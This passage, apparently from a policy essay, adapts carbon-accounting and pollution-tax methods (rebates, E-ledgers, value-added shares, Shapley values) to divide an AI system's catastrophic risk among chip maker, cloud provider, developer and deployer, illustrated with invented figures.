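| Full charges | 20 | 40 | 10 | −5 | 15 if it runs, 0 if it closes |
| Full charges with a rebate of 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Half shares look much better in this comparison, since somewhat too little care is preferable here to losing a useful system. Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, call this kind of loss a "decisive objection" to charging everyone for the total. In their example, five factories each cause harm of 100 even after sensible precautions, and each pays 500, so too few firms would build factories. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, makes a similar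 point about farm runoff, where a regulator can measure the pollution in a stream but not each farm's contribution. Farmers who can't refuse a tax on the stream's total pollution can still give up farming.

The remedy is a fixed rebate. If the government returns $10 million a year to each of the two companies whatever they do, their total charges fall from $40 million to $20 million and the system stays open. Each company still saves $10 million for every unit of effort, because its effort doesn't change the rebate. In general, the total rebate has to be *n* − 1 times the harm that remains when everyone makes the right effort. Each of the five factories would get back 400 and pay only for its own 100.

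The rebate must not depend on what the companies pay. If the government refunded half of every bill, each unit of effort would save a company only 5, the same incentive as under half shares. Cooter and Porat therefore base the payment on the harm that would remain under the best precautions, not on the harm that occurs.

The regulator has to estimate the correct rebate, and an error in either direction causes losses. If the correct rebate is 20 but the regulator sets it at 15, a system worth 32 a year closes, although society would have gained 2 from it. If the regulator sets the rebate at 25, a system worth 28 stays open, although society loses 2. According to Segerson, a regulator setting charges for water pollution needs to know the cost of reducing pollution, the damage it does, and how each polluter's efforts affect the total. Cooter and Porat recommend basing liability on the group's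 total only where the authorities can verify that total.

One of the main attractions of charging for the total is that a regulator can verify a river's pollution by taking samples. This doesn't carry over to AI, because the research assistant's 10 units are an estimate of something that may never happen. But the regulator still needs only one figure for the whole chain and does not have to work out how much of the risk each company caused.

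That second advantage is weaker once there is a rebate. Each factory's rebate leaves it paying for its own smoke, but nobody can identify the chip maker's part of the research assistant's risk. The formula sets the total rebate but not how to divide it among the four companies, so they would argue over rebates much as they would over shares. But a company that lost the argument would still have the right incentive to reduce the risk, as long as it stayed in business.

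Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, doubts that governments would keep paying such rebates. If pollution was unexpectedly low, polluters would pay little tax but still collect the full rebate. In the two-company example, if the harm fell to 8, the companies would owe 16 in charges and receive 20, so the government would pay them a net 4 a year even though their system still carried some risk.

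Karp also finds a reason why the bills might be smaller than they look. If the regulator adjusts the tax rate until pollution reaches a target, a firm taxed on everyone's pollution gains much more from a low rate than a firm taxed only on its own. Firms may therefore pollute less to bring the rate down. Under some conditions, each firm ends up with a smaller bill than if it had been taxed only on its own pollution, especially if the firms are patient or the rate adjusts quickly. Florida has used an adjustable rate under the Everglades Forever Act, which raises land taxes if total phosphorus levels do not fall.

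### Companies that act together

All of this assumes that each company decides for itself. But companies in an AI supply chain negotiate constantly, and full charges give them a reason to coordinate their safety work. If the developer and deployer choose their efforts jointly, each unit of effort cuts both of their bills by 10. Their best choice is then two units each, which eliminates the expected harm of 40 but also costs 40, so society gains nothing from the effort. The companies prefer this to closing the system because they then owe no charges and keep 5 of the 45 they earn.

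*Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) reports laboratory tests of taxes on a group's total pollution. Emissions came close to the best level when participants could not communicate, but fell well below it when they could. The paper shows that a regulator can correct for this by scaling the tax.

In the two-company example, the correction halves each company's charge. If the companies decide jointly, they save 10 per unit of effort under these half shares and make the right amount of effort. *Nonpoint source pollution*, an experimental study of a group tax divided by the number of firms, notes that such a tax achieves the best result only if polluters cooperate. The choice between full charges and half shares therefore depends partly on whether the companies act separately or together. Firms that bargain well enough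 could also replace full charges with private contracts.

Cooter and Porat prefer a third rule, under which every company pays for all harm above a target and nothing for harm below it. In their example, five factories release 600 units of pollution against a target of 500, and each pays for all 100 excess units. In the two-company example, the target would be 20. Each company then has the full incentive to bring the harm down to 20, and even companies that act together gain nothing by reducing it further.

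| Net gain from safety effort (millions of dollars a year) | Companies decide separately | Companies decide jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Full charges | 10 | 0 |
| Half shares | 7.5 | 10 |
| Full charges above a target of 20 | 10 | 10 |

When the companies meet the target they pay nothing, although an expected harm of 20 remains. They would therefore keep running any system worth more than the 10 they spend on effort, but society benefits only if the system is worth more than 30. Cooter and Porat would add a fixed tax on taking part, equal to the remaining harm. The tax would be 100 for each of the five factories, which Cooter and Porat consider more practical than a subsidy of 400. But a regulator would need the same estimate to set the target as to set the rebate.

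Companies could also merge. If the developer bought the deployer, the combined company would pay for the 20 once instead of twice and would keep 15 of its 45. It would also make the right effort, because it would bear the whole harm. But Cooter and Porat warn that firms would merge just to reduce their bills. A full count would therefore favour a company such as Google, which does several of the chain's jobs, over separate companies that do the same work. The regulator would also have to withdraw the rebate after a merger. Otherwise the combined company would pay 20, receive 20, and face no net charge for its risk.

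### The chip maker's industry-wide bill

A company that supplies many chains is charged the most. Customers' use of its products typically accounts for 90% of an oil and gas company's total emissions, according to the World Resources Institute. ExxonMobil says it does not set targets for scope 3 emissions and calls the protocol "flawed and counterproductive" for managing a company's emissions. The NewClimate Institute, a climate policy research group, replies that these emissions result directly from the company's decision to produce oil and gas. It therefore objects to calling them "indirect", which might suggest to investors that the company can do nothing about them.

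The chip maker that supplies five chains is in a similar position. The chains' total risk is 42 units, of which 2 come from the possible attack on a flaw in the chip maker's processors. At $1 million per unit, the chip maker pays $42 million a year under a full count, and the deployer in each chain pays $10 million.

The size of that bill is not in itself a mistake. Suppose the chip maker could fix the flaw for $1.5 million a year. If it is charged in full for the attack, the fix saves it $2 million, so it makes the repair. With a quarter share, the fix would save it only $0.5 million, and it would leave the flaw in place. Here the full charge does what the GHG Protocol's defenders hope, because it motivates a supplier that could remove a risk from every chain at once.

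The derivation gives each company a share of 1, so the regulator must still count the attack only once in the chip maker's account. If it added up the five chains' reports, the chip maker would pay for the same attack five times and would be willing to spend up to $10 million to prevent an expected harm of $2 million.

Even with the attack counted correctly, $40 million of the chip maker's bill comes from risks that its repair does not reduce. The chip maker could reduce them by selling fewer processors, as an oil company can reduce its customers' emissions by selling less oil, but this would also deprive hospitals and weather forecasters of computing power. Its bill would grow as developers trained more dangerous models, even if its own processors became safer. A rebate could return most of the $40 million, but the regulator would have to estimate in advance how much risk should remain in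 every chain that uses the chips.

The bill also has to depend on something the chip maker can noticeably change. Karp points out that a charge on total pollution works only if each polluter realises that its own actions affect the total. Drivers don't realise this, because there are too many of them. The four companies behind one research assistant could see how their own precautions affected its 10 units. But if a regulator charged thousands of small deployers for the risk of the whole industry, no deployer could change its own bill much.

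## The case for placing the whole risk at one end of the chain

If each unit of risk has a single holder, the research assistant adds 10 units to the accounts instead of 40. The regulator doesn't have to calculate rebates, but it does have to choose the holder. Climate accounting offers several rules for that choice, and each would assign the risk to a different company in the AI supply chain.

### Extraction, production and consumption

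Suppose the Indian mill that made the Danish builder's steel beam burned Australian coal. Extraction-based accounting attributes emissions to whoever extracted the fuel, so it assigns the beam's two tonnes to Australia rather than to the producer, India, or the consumer, Denmark.

The chip maker is the closest match to the coal mine in the AI supply chain, since every chain needs processors. The developer resembles the steel mill because it makes the model that could help design a weapon. The deployer resembles the builder because it buys the model and uses it.

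All of these matches are debatable. Training data is a raw material too, and articles about dangerous pathogens may contribute more to a weapon than any processor does. The cloud provider's machines generate the assistant's answers, so the cloud provider could count as the producer. The deployer sells the assistant to biologists, who could count as the real consumers.

A charge on chip makers would be the simplest to collect, because there are far fewer chip makers than deployers, but a charge on consumption is harder to evade. If a country taxes carbon emissions from its steel mills, steelmaking may move abroad and the steel may return as imports. The emissions counted from the country's own production then fall without any benefit to the climate. *Consumption-based carbon accounting* (Afionis, Sakai and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers disagree about how often carbon prices cause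 such moves. However, growth in the emissions that rich countries import has outweighed their cuts at home. Likewise, a country that charged only its own developers would give its deployers a reason to switch to foreign models. A charge on deployers would apply whichever model they used.

Counting emissions by consumption instead of production changes some national figures only moderately. *Fairness in Emissions Accounting* (Düvel and García-Portela, 2026) cites figures for China of 8 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per person by production and 7.2 by consumption. The difference can be much larger for a country that imports a lot. Afionis and colleagues cite research showing that British consumption caused as many emissions abroad as at home. Worldwide, 20–25% of carbon dioxide emissions come from making goods for international trade. The rest are assigned to the same country under either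 rule.

In the research assistant's chain, the developer's account falls from 10 units under a production rule to zero under a consumption rule, because one company makes the model and another uses it. A company that did every job in the chain would hold 10 units under any of the rules.

Düvel and García-Portela point out that producers release carbon emissions but would not have made the product without demand from consumers, so causation alone doesn't determine which end of the chain should be held responsible. Their moderate defence of consumption-based accounting relies instead on who could have known about the harm and avoided it.

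They also argue that it only matters who emitted what if duties should follow contributions. Friends who split a restaurant bill by income don't have to remember who ordered which dish. Similarly, a government that wanted the richest company in the AI supply chain to pay for safety could tax its profits without deciding who holds the 10 units.

### How E-ledgers work

An E-ledger moves emissions from company to company along with the product. Kaplan and Ramanna (2026), in *E-ledgers Carbon Accounting*, set out the bookkeeping for this system, which they first proposed in 2021. A company records its direct emissions, such as those from its furnaces, and adds the emissions that its suppliers report for the goods and services it buys. It then assigns the total to its own products, according to what went into each. When it sells a product, it removes that product's emissions from its ledger,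 and the buyer adds the same amount to its own. Over a year,

closing balance = opening balance + direct emissions + emissions in purchases − emissions in products sold

*Accounting for Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Removals* (Kaplan and Ramanna, 2024) includes a sample statement for a company whose own operations emit 2,600 tonnes of greenhouse gases and whose purchases add 33,800. The company has 36,400 tonnes to pass on, and can lower that total only by cutting its own emissions, choosing cleaner suppliers or paying someone to remove carbon from the atmosphere.

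E-ledgers give each tonne of emissions one owner at a time, so the ledgers add up to the actual total. Auditors check direct emissions only once, where they occur. When a consumer buys a product, its emissions move to a ledger that the consumer's country keeps, so individuals don't have to keep their own. E-ledgers therefore assign emissions to the same final holder as consumption-based accounting does, but they also record every transfer.

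Carbon Measures, a coalition of companies that includes ExxonMobil, launched in October 2025 to turn the idea into a working standard. The method was then still a prototype, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Carbon Measures Coalition Signals Growing Momentum for Ledger-Based Carbon Accounting* (2025). The coalition and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) later set up an expert panel, which ICC says Ramanna co-chairs. The panel's principles, set out in ICC's *Mission, Opportunity, and Principles* (2026), require each unit of emissions to belong to "one and only one entity" at any time. The panel has yet to design the full framework.

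### The research assistant's ledger

To apply such a ledger to the research assistant, someone has to decide how much risk each company adds. This can't be measured, so the entries below are invented.

| Company | Units received from supplier | Units added | Units in the product it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud provider | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Developer | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Deployer | 8 | 2 | 10 |

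A regulator could end the ledger at the deployer, which would then keep all 10 units. If the ledger extended to users, the deployer would pass the 10 units on to them. With 1,000 laboratories as customers, each would receive a hundredth of a unit, including a laboratory where someone planned to make a weapon.

Ending the ledger at the deployer has some advantages. The deployer ends up with 10 units however the companies divide the additions, so the companies have less reason to argue about shares. The ledger also handles risks that several chains have in common. Suppose the chip maker's 2 units come from the attack on a processor flaw that threatens five chains. The chip maker would pass 0.4 units to each of its five customers, and each deployer would end up with 8.4. The total is 42 units, which correctly counts the shared 2 units once.

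The chip maker would also have a reason to repair the flaw, even though it holds no risk after the sale. At $1 million per unit, the repair would save each deployer $0.4 million a year. If the companies in between passed on the cost, the chip maker could charge up to $2 million more for repaired processors, and the repair costs $1.5 million.

A trial at GT Tire, a manufacturer in Indonesia, gives some evidence that buyers can influence suppliers in this way. Kaplan and Ramanna report that when the company asked its suppliers about lower-carbon materials, one offered carbon black with 38% lower emissions and another offered steel with 43% lower emissions. The company calculated that these and other changes could cut a tyre's emissions by 22%, but the price would rise by about 30%. A European carmaker was interested for its luxury models. These were offers and estimates rather than actual cuts.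 The World Resources Institute also objects that the trial covered only four of the tyre's 200 raw materials. Those four, however, made up about 86% of its weight.

### Risk that arises after the sale

By the time a mill sells a steel beam, the emissions from making it are already in the atmosphere, and an auditor can check them. Much of the research assistant's risk arises only after the developer has sold access to the model. If the deployer switched off its safeguards, the chance of a safeguard failure would rise from 2% to 100%, and the risk from 10 units to 500. Another deployer might use the same model only to summarise contracts for its own lawyers, which would carry almost no risk. Kaplan and Ramanna's rules require similar products, made in similar ways, to have the same figure, so both deployers would receive 8 units with the model.

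A deployer could correct the figure upward in its own entry, but not downward. If it switched off the safeguards, it would add 492 units to the 8 it received. If it halved the chance of a safeguard failure, the actual risk would fall to 5, so it would have to enter minus 3. An E-ledger does not allow that entry, because companies may subtract only carbon that someone has removed from the atmosphere. A company that avoids emissions has less to add. The deployer could therefore reduce its own entry to zero, but it would still hold 8 units for a system with a risk of 5.

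Rented computing power causes another mismatch. The E-liability Institute, which Kaplan and Ramanna founded to promote their method, gives a rule for leased buildings in its *FAQ* (2023). The emissions transfer to the tenant for the length of the lease and then back to the landlord. If the same rule applied to processors, the developer would return the cloud provider's units when it finished training, but would keep the dangerous model.

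The World Resources Institute objects that even for carbon, E-ledgers would let producers pass their emissions on to customers and ignore the harm their products do in use. A fertiliser maker would pass on its factory's emissions and never record those from spreading the fertiliser on fields. NewClimate Institute's *Why scope 3 emissions accounting matters* raises the same concern about the coalition Carbon Measures, whose approach could let companies delay changes to polluting businesses. The coalition says it wants to complement the GHG Protocol, but NewClimate Institute doubts this because ExxonMobil has strongly criticised the protocol.

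Supporters of E-ledgers reply that companies choose what they buy but don't dictate what their customers do. Kaplan and Ramanna (*Comments from Professors Kaplan and Ramanna*, 2025) told California's climate regulator that nobody can audit an action that hasn't happened yet. They added that counting a tonne of emissions in several accounts encourages free-riding, because no single company has to take its figure seriously. Ramanna also argues that customers' preferences drive emissions and better information can change those preferences. On this view, passing emissions to customers gives them information that can affect what they buy.

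The World Resources Institute answers that product designers routinely estimate how people will use a product, so companies can estimate the resulting emissions too. In AI, the argument about audits is a reason against using a ledger, because the research assistant's catastrophe has not happened and its 10 units would not belong on a ledger by Kaplan and Ramanna's standard. The E-liability Institute says its method could also track modern slavery, but forced labour in a factory, unlike the catastrophe, has already happened when the goods leave.

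Kaplan and Ramanna have since added a rule about emissions from product use. It applies to companies that sell to consumers, when using the product takes energy and its design affects the emissions. A washing machine maker would disclose the emissions per wash but not the total, because it does not control how often people do their laundry. The figure stays outside the ledger. They accept that this will often involve multiple counting, since a carmaker, an oil company and a tyre maker may each disclose emissions for the same kilometre.

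A developer could disclose something similar, such as how often its model gives dangerous answers in a thousand attempts by testers, which would help a deployer compare models. But the rule as written would not require this because the developer sells to another business, an exemption the World Resources Institute sees no good reason for. A rate per use is also less informative about catastrophic risk than about emissions from washing clothes. A thousand washes cause about a thousand times the emissions of one, but a million harmless questions may add nothing to the risk, while a single answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

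### Models without a customer

If a developer uses a powerful model only for its own research, the risk stays on the developer's ledger because there is no outside buyer. That seems right, since the developer both makes and uses the model. However, Kaplan and Ramanna require companies to assign all the emissions on their ledgers to their products. A factory, for example, spreads the emissions from building a machine over the goods the machine makes. If the internal model helped write the software for a chatbot, the chatbot's customers would take on part of the internal model's risk, even though they had never used that model and could do nothing to make it safer.

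Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. They send no invoice and may not know who has a copy. In their comments to California's regulator, Kaplan and Ramanna tie the transfer of emissions to an invoice, a bill of sale or a similar record, so a free download might leave the whole risk with the developer. The E-liability Institute treats waste that nobody will buy similarly, requiring the company to assign the waste's emissions to its own products. But a developer that gave away its only model would have no other product to assign the risk to.

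If downloads did count as transfers, the ledger would have to account for copies. A tonne of carbon dioxide moves from the seller's ledger to the buyer's, but downloading a model leaves the original in place. If 1,000 organisations downloaded a model with 10 units of risk, dividing the risk equally would assign each 0.01 units, even if one of them removed the safeguards and created 500 units. Assigning each the full 10 units would put 10,000 on the ledgers, whatever the actual risk.

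Afionis and colleagues note that governments list emissions from international aviation and shipping separately in climate accounts, without assigning them to any country, because they were unsure how to allocate them. A regulator that assigned all of an AI system's risk to a single holder would need a default holder for freely downloadable models, or their risk could likewise be left out of everyone's total.

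Kaplan and Ramanna propose that a buyer whose supplier provides no emissions data enter the highest value in the accepted data for that type of product. *Standardizing carbon accounting worldwide with a single, robust, cost-effective system* (Aussilloux, Coatanlem and Ramanna, 2026) also proposes raising such default values over about five years. Suppliers that kept their figures secret would then lose customers. A similar rule could encourage developers to assess the models they give away, since deployers would otherwise have to enter a high figure. But regulators have no measured catastrophic risks from which to take the highest value.

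### Rewarding a lower total

Accounts can add up correctly and still reward the wrong actions. Dietzenbacher, Cazcarro and Arto (2020), in *Towards a more effective climate policy on international trade*, start from the principle that countries should get credit for lowering global emissions and a penalty for raising them. They find that neither production-based nor consumption-based accounting satisfies this principle.

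Suppose a country stops making a product that causes two tonnes of emissions and imports a substitute that causes three. Global emissions rise by one tonne, but the country's production account falls by two. Consumption-based accounting avoids that mistake but makes another. If a country cleans up a factory that produces only for export, global emissions fall while its own consumption account stays the same, because the saving is counted in the accounts of the countries that import the goods.

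Both failures carry over to AI. Under a production rule, a developer could retire its own model, with 10 units of risk, and resell a rival's model with 15. The developer's account would fall to zero, but total risk would rise by 5. Under a consumption rule, a developer that halved its model's dangerous capability would cut the deployer's account from 10 units to 5 but leave its own unchanged. The developer would gain only if the deployer was willing to pay more for a safer model.

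Dietzenbacher and colleagues propose to correct consumption accounts with credits and penalties. They compare the emissions from making a country's imports with the emissions from making the same goods at home. Countries whose trade saves more than average get a credit, and those whose trade saves less get a penalty. The credits and penalties cancel out, so the world total stays correct.

A simplified version for AI might compare two deployers that each buy a model and hold 10 units of risk. If they had built their own models, the first would have held 14 units and the second 12, so buying reduced their risk by 4 and 2 units, an average of 3. The first deployer therefore gets a credit of 1 and holds 9 units, and the second gets a penalty of 1 and holds 11, which keeps the total at 20.

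When Dietzenbacher and colleagues applied their method to 41 countries and regions, most results were close to ordinary consumption accounts. In 2009 the largest penalties were 129 million tonnes for China and 72 million for the United States, about 2% and 1% of their consumption accounts. Governments could strengthen the incentive by multiplying every credit and penalty by the same factor, and the credits and penalties would still sum to zero. With a factor of five, the two deployers would hold 5 and 15 units.

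In trade, the comparison uses published data on each industry's emissions. The 14 and 12 units are estimates for models that nobody built, and a factor of five would also multiply any error in them.

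## The case for splitting the risk into shares that add up

Splitting the risk gives every company behind the research assistant a share of its 10 units. Lenzen and colleagues find this more intuitive than assigning everything to one end of the chain, because suppliers and customers both contribute to the damage. They also expect sharing to get neighbouring companies in the chain to talk to each other. For example, a deployer that holds some of the developer's risk has a reason to ask the developer about safety.

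The shares are hard to choose because countless sets of four numbers add up to the same total. A good rule should at least give the same result when the companies reorganize on paper without changing the system.

### How a reseller changes the shares

In 2004, Bastianoni, Pulselli and Tiezzi proposed a rule for greenhouse gases that fails this test, as Lenzen and colleagues show. Three firms in a supply chain emit 50, 30 and 20 units. The rule adds each firm's emissions to those of all the firms before it in the chain, which gives 50, 80 and 100. These add up to 230, so the rule multiplies each by 100/230. The results are 22, 35 and 43 units, which add up to the actual total of 100.

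Now a middleman buys the third firm's product and resells it but emits nothing. The middleman's running total is also 100, so the sum rises to 330 and the shares become 15.2, 24.2, 30.3 and 30.3. The first firm's share falls by about 30%, although it makes the same product in the same way.

The same thing happens if a reseller buys access to the developer's model and sells it to the deployer. The table uses the invented entries from the research assistant's ledger.

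| Company | Units added | Running total | Share without reseller | Share with reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 2 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Cloud provider | 1 | 3 | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| Developer | 5 | 8 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
| Reseller | 0 | 8 | – | 2.58 |
| Deployer | 2 | 10 | 4.35 | 3.23 |

The deployer cuts its account by a quarter just by buying the model through a reseller it doesn't own. If it owned the reseller, it would hold 5.81 units in all.

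If each company keeps half of the risk and passes on the other half, the same defect appears. Without the reseller, the deployer receives 3 units, adds 2 and keeps 2.5, and the laboratories that use the assistant hold the other 2.5. With the reseller, the deployer receives only 1.5 units and keeps 1.75. Lenzen and colleagues warn that fixed percentages encourage companies to divide themselves up on paper, but their glass-jar example suggests that the benefit goes to whoever is further down the chain. When the food manufacturer sells through an agent, the consumer's share halves, while the manufacturer and the agent together hold more than the manufacturer did alone.

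### Shares based on value added

Lenzen and colleagues solve the reseller problem by letting the fraction vary. A company's value added is what it earns from its sales minus what it pays other companies for inputs. Company *i* keeps the following fraction of all the risk it receives or adds, and passes the rest to its customers:

fraction kept = *vᵢ* ÷ (*xᵢ* − *Tᵢᵢ*)

Here *vᵢ* is value added and *xᵢ* is total output. *Tᵢᵢ* is output that one branch sells to another, so subtracting it leaves sales to outsiders. The original formula describes whole industries, but the paper also applies it to single firms. A reseller that charges exactly what it paid has no value added, so it keeps no share and everyone else's share stays the same.

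The next table applies the formula to the research assistant, using invented sums in millions of dollars a year. The cloud provider's purchases are the yearly cost of its processors.

| Company | Buys for | Sells for | Fraction kept | Units received | Units added | Units kept | Units passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 25 | 50 | 50% | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud provider | 50 | 80 | 37.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
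| Developer | 80 | 100 | 20% | 1.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Deployer | 100 | 125 | 20% | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

The laboratories hold the last 5.6 units, which brings the total to 10.

To see why mergers need not matter, follow the chip maker's 2 units. Each company passes on a fraction equal to its purchases divided by its sales, so the fraction that reaches the laboratories is

25/50 × 50/80 × 80/100 × 100/125 = 25/125 = 20%

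When the shares are multiplied, every price between the first and the last appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so it cancels out. If the cloud provider and the developer merge, 50/80 × 80/100 is replaced by 50/100, which is equal to it, and the laboratories still get 0.4 of the chip maker's 2 units. Splitting a company in two adds another price, which also cancels out.

Lenzen and colleagues prove this for a chain in which each company sells only to the next and buys only from the one before. Their proof covers impacts that begin earlier in the chain than the merging companies, and the result doesn't hold for everything the merging companies add themselves. A developer separate from its cloud provider passes on 80/100 of its own 5 units and keeps 1. If the two merge, the new company passes on only 50/100 of those 5 units and keeps 2.5. The merger raises the two companies'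 combined share from 2 units to 3.5.

This effect is small in the glass-jar example. If the glassmaker and the container maker merged, their combined share would rise only from 3.64 hectares to 3.68, because nearly all the land use comes from the sand mine further up the chain. In the research assistant's chain, however, half of the risk enters at the developer, so a developer that owned its data centres could reduce its share of the risk by moving them into a separate company and renting them back.

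The regulator could avoid this simply by dividing all 10 units in proportion to value added, instead of passing risk from company to company. The four companies add $25 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million, so they would hold 2.5, 3, 2 and 2.5 units. If the cloud provider and the developer merged, they would still hold 5 units between them. This method also doesn't need invented figures for how much risk each company adds. But it leaves out the laboratories and bases each share only on money.

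### Value added and influence over safety

Lenzen and colleagues defend value added as a proxy for control. A company that adds a lot of value usually transforms its inputs, while one that adds little acts more like an agent for its suppliers. They also note that a company's share of an impact shrinks with its distance from the source, and they think its influence shrinks too.

Some of the organisations that tried out their method objected that value added also reflects scarcity and what consumers want. If a processor shortage lets the chip maker charge $65 million for what it used to sell for $50 million, the fraction it keeps rises from 50% to about 62%. The cloud provider's fraction falls from 37.5% to about 19% if it can't raise its own price. These fractions change even though neither company has become more or less able to prevent a catastrophe.

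Safety spending can distort the shares too. Wages count as part of value added, but payments to contractors reduce it. If the developer pays an outside firm $10 million a year to test its model, its purchases rise to $90 million and its share of the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If it spends the same amount on its own testers, its share stays at 20%. Outside testing may well be better, but reducing the developer's share of the risk is a strange reason to prefer it.

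*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, but that they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. A small deployer with thin margins might be the only company in the chain that knows who its customers are. Dividing the risk by value added would give that deployer a small share because it earns little, regardless of how much it could do to improve safety.

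Critics also raised the case of destructive industries that add little value. Lenzen and colleagues replied that responsibility should follow knowledge and influence rather than the size of the impact, so most of it may belong to firms later in the supply chain whose demand drives the extraction. That is reasonable for a quarry that sells cheap sand, but harder to accept for a developer that sells access to a dangerous model for barely more than it costs to run, because the developer decided what the model can do.

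A developer's purchases may exceed its sales. Suppose the cloud provider charges the developer $125 million instead of $80 million, and the developer still sells access for $100 million. Its value added is minus $25 million, so the fraction it keeps is minus 25%. It receives 0.8 units of risk and adds 5, for a total of 5.8. Its account is therefore minus 1.45, and it passes 7.25 units to the deployer, more than it had. The accounts still add up to 10, but the negative share makes the developer appear to have reduced the risk by losing money, even though it added 5 units.

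Lenzen and colleagues require every fraction to lie between zero and one, but they don't say what to do when a developer's value added is negative. A regulator could treat negative value added as zero, which would leave the developer with no share of the risk. It could also average value added over several years, on the view that a developer spends heavily now to earn more later. The formula also fails for a model given away free, because it would divide by sales of zero.

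It is unclear from published accounts how common negative value added is. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. The remaining $8 billion doesn't necessarily mean that purchases exceeded sales, because a company can have positive value added and still lose money after paying its staff. But Anthropic had also committed to pay for $518 billion of computing power, most of which it can't cancel. If these payments exceeded revenue in any year, the formula could assign no risk to a leading developer.

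### Other ways to set the fraction

Some of the organisations that Lenzen and colleagues consulted suggested using gross operating surplus, roughly what remains of value added after wages. A company can choose how to spend this surplus, so it indicates who could afford to reduce the harm. But Lenzen and colleagues point out that this measure loses the protection against mergers.

In *Distance-based shared responsibility*, Temurshoev and Miller replace value added with a producer's average distance from the suppliers of labour and capital. A short distance suggests that the producer does much of the work itself, so it gets a larger share. They reason about influence in the same way as Lenzen and colleagues, and a scarce processor or an outsourced test could still make their measure misleading about safety.

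Both methods mainly pass impact from suppliers to their customers. In the value-added table, the chip maker is assigned none of the 8 units that the other companies add. Lenzen and colleagues say their method can also run from users back to suppliers. Van den Ende, Mandel and Rusinowska combine the two directions in *Network-based allocation of responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions*. Their axioms imply that a company's responsibility should shrink by a constant factor with each step between it and the emissions. If the factor is zero, the result is scope 1. Other settings give consumption-based accounting or its counterpart for those who earn income from emissions, and all of them avoid double counting.

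However, a constant discount for each step seems likely to bring back the reseller problem, because a reseller adds a step. Van den Ende has since studied how changes to the network alter the shares.

Carbon Brief's *How to fairly share emissions from goods traded around the world* describes a proposal to divide emissions according to who gains from the absence of a carbon price. Producers and consumers both save money when nobody charges them for the damage, and the steepness of the supply and demand curves determines how much each side saves. Suppose that, for each dollar of a small charge on the research assistant, the laboratories would bear 60 cents through higher prices and the companies would bear 40 cents. The laboratories would then hold 6 units and the companies 4. This is fair in one sense, because those who gain from the missing charge would share responsibility for the damage.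 But a laboratory that depends on the assistant gains a lot from its low price, even though it may have no influence over its safety.

### Equal shares and the Shapley value

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, bases each company's share of the risk on what it contributes. If the four companies join the chain one at a time, a company's share is the average increase in risk when it joins, taken over every possible order. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) uses this method to divide carbon emissions between power stations and electricity users.

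For the research assistant, suppose all four companies are necessary and nobody can replace them. The risk is then zero until the last company joins, when it jumps to 10 units. There are 24 possible orders, and each company comes last in 6 of them. Its average contribution is therefore 10 × 6/24, or 2.5 units. The Shapley value gives a reason for the equal split, which might otherwise seem arbitrary.

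The method also sensibly gives a share of zero to a reseller that the deployer could do without, because that reseller never raises the risk, no matter when it joins. But if the developer sold only through that reseller, the reseller would become the fifth necessary company and each share would fall to 2 units.

Mergers are more of a problem. If the cloud provider and the developer merge, the three remaining companies hold 3.33 units each. The merged company holds less than the 5 units its two halves held before, and the chip maker and the deployer take on the difference. The table compares the rules, using an ordinary reseller that adds no value and that the deployer could bypass.

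| Rule | Deployer buys directly | Deployer buys from reseller | Cloud provider and developer, separate | Cloud provider and developer, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals, scaled down | 4.35 | 3.23 | 4.78 | 4.00 |
| Keep half, pass on half | 2.50 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Keep a fraction set by value added | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| Divide all 10 units by value added | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
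| Equal split among all companies | 2.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| Shapley value | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 3.33 |

Splitting the risk directly by value added is the only rule that passes both tests, but it is also the one least related to what causes a catastrophe.

The Shapley value can be unfair even when nobody merges. If the deployer switched off its safeguards and raised the risk to 500 units, all four companies would still be necessary, so each would be assigned 125 units. The chip maker's share would grow fiftyfold because of a decision it had no part in. By contrast, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that removing a model's safety guardrails should reduce the developer's legal liability and increase that of the deployer or user.

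*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), which uses the Shapley value to measure responsibility for an outcome, cautions that the values should be used to compare players within one game, not across models. If a chip maker is assigned 2.5 units in each of two chains, the two figures might therefore rest on quite different assumptions about who was necessary.

### Incentives under balanced shares

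Gopalakrishnan, Granot and colleagues (2021), in *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains*, make the best-developed case for the Shapley value in carbon accounting. They study supply chains in which several firms jointly cause emissions and pay either a carbon tax or an internal carbon price. The firms' shares must add up to the chain's actual footprint.

The Shapley value gives companies unequal shares if they are responsible for different parts of the total. *The Shapley Value for Upstream Responsibility Games* (Radványi, 2018) relates such problems to airport games, in which airlines share the cost of a runway. Small planes need only the first stretch and large planes need all of it, so the Shapley value divides the cost of each stretch equally among the airlines whose planes need it.

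Suppose each AI company answers for the risk it adds and for everything its suppliers add, with each risk split equally among the companies that answer for it. All four companies split the chip maker's 2 units, and all but the chip maker split the cloud provider's 1. The developer and the deployer split the developer's 5, and the deployer keeps its own 2. The chip maker then holds 0.5 units, the cloud provider 0.83, the developer 3.33 and the deployer 5.33. If a reseller also had to answer for its suppliers, the deployer's share would fall to 4.32, so adding a reseller would no longer leave the other companies' shares unchanged.

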